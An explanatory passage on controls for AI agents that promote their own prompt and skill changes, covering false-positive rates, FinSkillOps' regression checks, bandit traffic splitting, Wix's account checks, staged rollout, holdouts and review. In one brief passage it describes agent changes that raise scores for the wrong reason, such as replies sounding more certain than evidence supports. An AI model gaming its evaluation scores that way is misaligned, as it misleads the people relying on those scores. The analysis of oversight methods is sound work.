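These rates are higher than the significance levels because about 70% of the effects were zero. Among 100 such changes, about 70 would have no effect, and a test at the 5% level would produce 3.5 false positives from them on average. Even if the test detected all 30 real effects, about 10% of its significant results would be false positives.

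In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), Berman, Pekelis and colleagues found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. This early stopping raised the share of false discoveries among those experiments from 33% to 40%. A false discovery led to an estimated loss of 1.95% in lift, the relative improvement over the old version. The estimate assumes that experimenters stop looking for better changes once they think they have found one.

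The arithmetic of selection holds for any noisy score, including an agent's. If 70 of an agent's 100 proposals had no effect, greedy acceptance would promote about 35 of them by chance. Even if the other 30 were all improvements and the agent promoted every one, more than half of the promoted changes would have no effect.

These percentages may not apply to prompt loops. In Hu and Tang's loops, most later rewrites were harmful, whereas most website changes had no effect. Website experiments also usually measure each change on new visits, while prompt loops tend to reuse the same tasks. An agent can also write dozens of candidates overnight, each modelled on an earlier winner, so a mistaken promotion can affect later candidates.

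### Few published outcomes for agents

Companies have published almost no data on user outcomes for agents that promote their own changes. LinkedIn's two-week trial is an exception, but it can't isolate the effect of the evolved prompt.

Research on stored skills has a similar gap. Li notes that benchmarks often report only final performance, not how the skill library changed along the way. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 systems on features including how they check a skill before storing it. The checks include unit tests, model judges and human review, and some systems have none. Such a comparison can't show whether users got better answers.

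### How FinSkillOps promotes a skill

*FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed release record. Its system answers questions about the reports companies file with the US financial regulator. The system's skills are written instructions, each with conditions for when to use it. One skill tells the system to use figures from the fiscal year mentioned in the question.

A model diagnoses wrong answers by searching the filings for evidence of what went wrong. When enough failures share a cause, it drafts or revises a skill. The system promotes the skill only if it meets three conditions:

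- **Improvement:** the system answers more of the targeted questions correctly with the skill than without it.
- **No regressions:** every correct answer in a protected set of questions stays correct.
- **Scope:** the skill never activates on control questions that it shouldn't affect.

The improvement condition is still greedy because it accepts a candidate for one extra correct answer. Ma and colleagues' method can also reject a candidate for insufficient benefit, but the rule sets no minimum gain. The targeted questions come from the same pool as the failures that prompted the skill. If the incumbent gets most of them wrong, a candidate has few correct answers to lose and may pass by getting one right by chance.

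In a 12-round study, the system promoted six of 33 proposals. Five of the six have reported error counts on the targeted questions. The largest drop was from 23 errors to 7, and the smallest was from 8 to 2. Even the smallest drop would be statistically significant under McNemar's test if the skill caused no new errors, so the weak improvement condition probably did little harm here.

The protected set held 120 questions, including 90 the system had previously answered correctly and 30 high-risk ones. Five candidates failed this check, with seven regressions in total. One skill split complex questions into steps. This helped on the questions it targeted, but it also made the system split simple questions and search for the wrong material.

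A protected set can still miss rare damage. If a skill breaks 1% of correct answers, a set of 120 correctly answered questions has about a 70% chance of including at least one that it breaks. Requiring every protected answer to stay correct can also be too strict when answers vary between runs. If each correct answer has a 1% chance of turning wrong through random variation, about 70% of harmless skills would fail.

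Ma and colleagues measured the benefit of the protected check in a separate experiment. Promoted skills raised accuracy on their targeted questions by an average of 78 percentage points without the check and 62 with it. But on a wider set of 114 questions, the system without the check scored 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.41. On two public benchmarks, it scored 0.11 and 0.09 points lower, and both differences could be due to chance. The intervals cover only variation between questions, so rerunning the whole skill-writing process might give a different result.

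Over the 12 rounds, the number of wrong or incomplete answers on 200 monitoring questions fell from 40 to 25. The new skills may not account for the whole drop, because Ma and colleagues also changed the diagnosis method and the rules for choosing skills during the study. In the six rounds without a promotion, the number did not change. Either the answers hardly varied or the software reused stored results, so the record doesn't show how much the number normally varies between runs.

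### Adaptive traffic in a model gateway

A gateway is software that passes an application's requests to language models, so it is a convenient place to divide traffic among variants. TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* describes how the company's open-source gateway does this and reports the company's own performance figures.

The method builds on Track-and-Stop, an algorithm for best-arm identification. It estimates which division of traffic would find the best variant with the fewest requests, then updates that estimate as feedback arrives. Clearly worse variants soon get little traffic, which leaves more for variants that are hard to tell apart. The gateway picks a variant at random for each request, using the current shares as probabilities, so it can handle many requests at once. The experiment stops when a statistical test that remains valid under repeated checking finds a winner,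 with a default error limit of 5%.

TensorZero claims that this cuts the average time to identify the best variant by 37% compared with an even split. The figure comes from simulations in which both methods used the same stopping rule. When a test compares one candidate with the current version and their scores are about equally noisy, the best split is close to even, so the reduction would be much smaller.

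The company also used real model answers to test two models, each with a simple and a detailed prompt, on finding names of people, places and organizations in text. The gateway chose the stronger model with the detailed prompt after somewhere between 959 and 1,255 requests. The scores came from comparing the models' answers with known correct ones, so this single run does not show how well the method works with user feedback.

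Late feedback could bias a test on live traffic. Suppose satisfied customers give a rating within minutes, while dissatisfied ones complain several days later. A new variant will then look better than it is in its first few days, because most of the complaints haven't arrived.

Changes in traffic can cause a similar problem. Suppose variants A and B each solve 70% of requests in an easy week and 50% in a hard one. Each gets 500 requests in the easy week, but in the hard week A gets 200 and B gets 800. A's overall success rate is 64% and B's is 58%, only because a larger share of B's requests came in the hard week. Comparing the variants within each week removes this difference.

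Once the gateway has found a winner, it sends all later traffic to that variant. If another variant becomes better after the underlying model or the users' requests change, the gateway won't detect this unless someone starts a new test.

### Release controls at Wix

*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes a customer-care assistant at the website-building company Wix. A skill can fail because of the customer's account, and the assistant's release process addresses this problem. The assistant does not promote its own skills, but self-improving agents face the same problem.

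Wix's software checks the customer's account before the language model chooses a skill and hides any skill that couldn't finish. For example, it hides the skill that connects a web domain to a site if the customer has a free plan. In about a month of traffic in June and July 2026, these checks blocked 59.4% of the possible pairings of a message about domains with one of ten domain skills.

Ashkenazi and colleagues then took 1,000 conversations in which the checks had blocked a relevant skill and replayed them with all ten skills visible. The model chose a blocked skill in 78 of them. A self-improving agent might respond to such a failure by rewriting the skill, even though no rewrite could make it work on that account.

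When engineers change the conditions under which a skill stops, they must update the matching account check. Tests then confirm that the skill and the check agree, including when account data is missing or out of date. The new version goes live only after it passes these tests, and engineers can restore the old one.

After release, Ashkenazi and colleagues monitor for three problems: the skill and its check no longer match, the account data is old, or another system has changed the meaning of a field. They did not measure whether these controls improved customer outcomes.

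### Staged release and rollback

A staged release starts with a small share of traffic and expands if nothing goes wrong. It can catch serious failures that offline tasks didn't cover, but it takes much longer to detect a small drop in performance.

Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a day and sends 1% of them to a candidate at first, as Nubank does. The candidate gets 100 sessions a day, so its measured success rate after one day has a typical error of about 5 points. A drop from 60% to 40% would be clear within a day and would cause about 20 extra failures, compared with 2,000 at full traffic. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power would take about three weeks at 1% of traffic. If the team checks the results every day, it needs a statistical test that allows for repeated checks.

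Later stages can provide a fairer estimate of the gain, because their sessions played no part in choosing the candidate.

Rollback limits how long a bad promotion stays in use. The software can also remove the edits or lessons the agent wrote during that time, but only if it recorded which variant was running when the agent wrote them. Neither LinkedIn nor Wix has published a measurement of how much harm rollback prevents.

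### Keeping the old version running

A company can also leave a small group of users on an older version after promoting a new one. Comparing this holdout group with other users measures the total gain from a series of promotions. Eppo, which sells software for such tests, explains that adding up the gains from winning experiments usually overstates that total. The winner's curse is one reason, but early gains can also fade as the novelty wears off, and changes can partly cancel each other out.

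With 10,000 sessions a day, a 5% holdout keeps 500 sessions a day on the old version. If the old version solves 60% of requests and the current one 63%, the company can detect the difference with 80% power in about five days. During the test, the holdout reduces the number of solved requests by about 15 a day.

Keeping the old version running also helps prevent lock-in. The company can judge both versions on new results instead of relying on the incumbent's old lucky score, and it can switch back if the old version becomes better. However, someone has to maintain the old version's tools, and the comparison ends if that version's underlying model is no longer available.

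### Expiry and re-testing

An expiry date forces the agent to retest a variant even if nobody has noticed that the variant is out of date. Ma and colleagues do not use fixed expiry dates, but they retire skills that other skills have replaced.

One of their skills checked that an answer covered every part of the question. It had become nearly inactive, and a newer skill did the same job. They removed it after a test showed that removing it made no protected answer worse. Replacements and removals cut the total length of the active skills from 421 to 347 tokens (word pieces), while their number stayed at four.

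Re-testing can also show that a skill helps less than expected from its promotion score. In the experiment with 114 questions, a skill for avoiding confusion between companies had raised accuracy on its targeted questions by 61 points when the system promoted it. Removing it later lowered the overall score by 0.12 on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.26. The skill activated on 19 of the 114 questions, so its average effect was likely to be small even if it worked well on those 19.

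A calculation skill passed its scope check, but live monitoring later showed that it activated too often on simple year-on-year questions. Ma and colleagues kept the skill and tightened the conditions for using it.

### Human review

A reviewer can reject a change that raises the score for the wrong reason, such as an instruction that makes replies sound more certain than the evidence supports. Ma and colleagues planned to send high-risk or unclear candidates to a financial expert for review, but no expert was available, so those candidates passed the review step automatically.

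Some systems give the review to a language model. Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, first check that a new skill's code runs, then have a teacher model help review it. A skill needs a review score of at least 0.60 out of 1 if it improves on a known type and 0.75 if it introduces a new type. The bar is higher for new types because each one gives the agent more options to choose among on every later question. Liu and colleagues tested this on benchmarks, so it is unclear how many harmful changes such a review would stop in live use.
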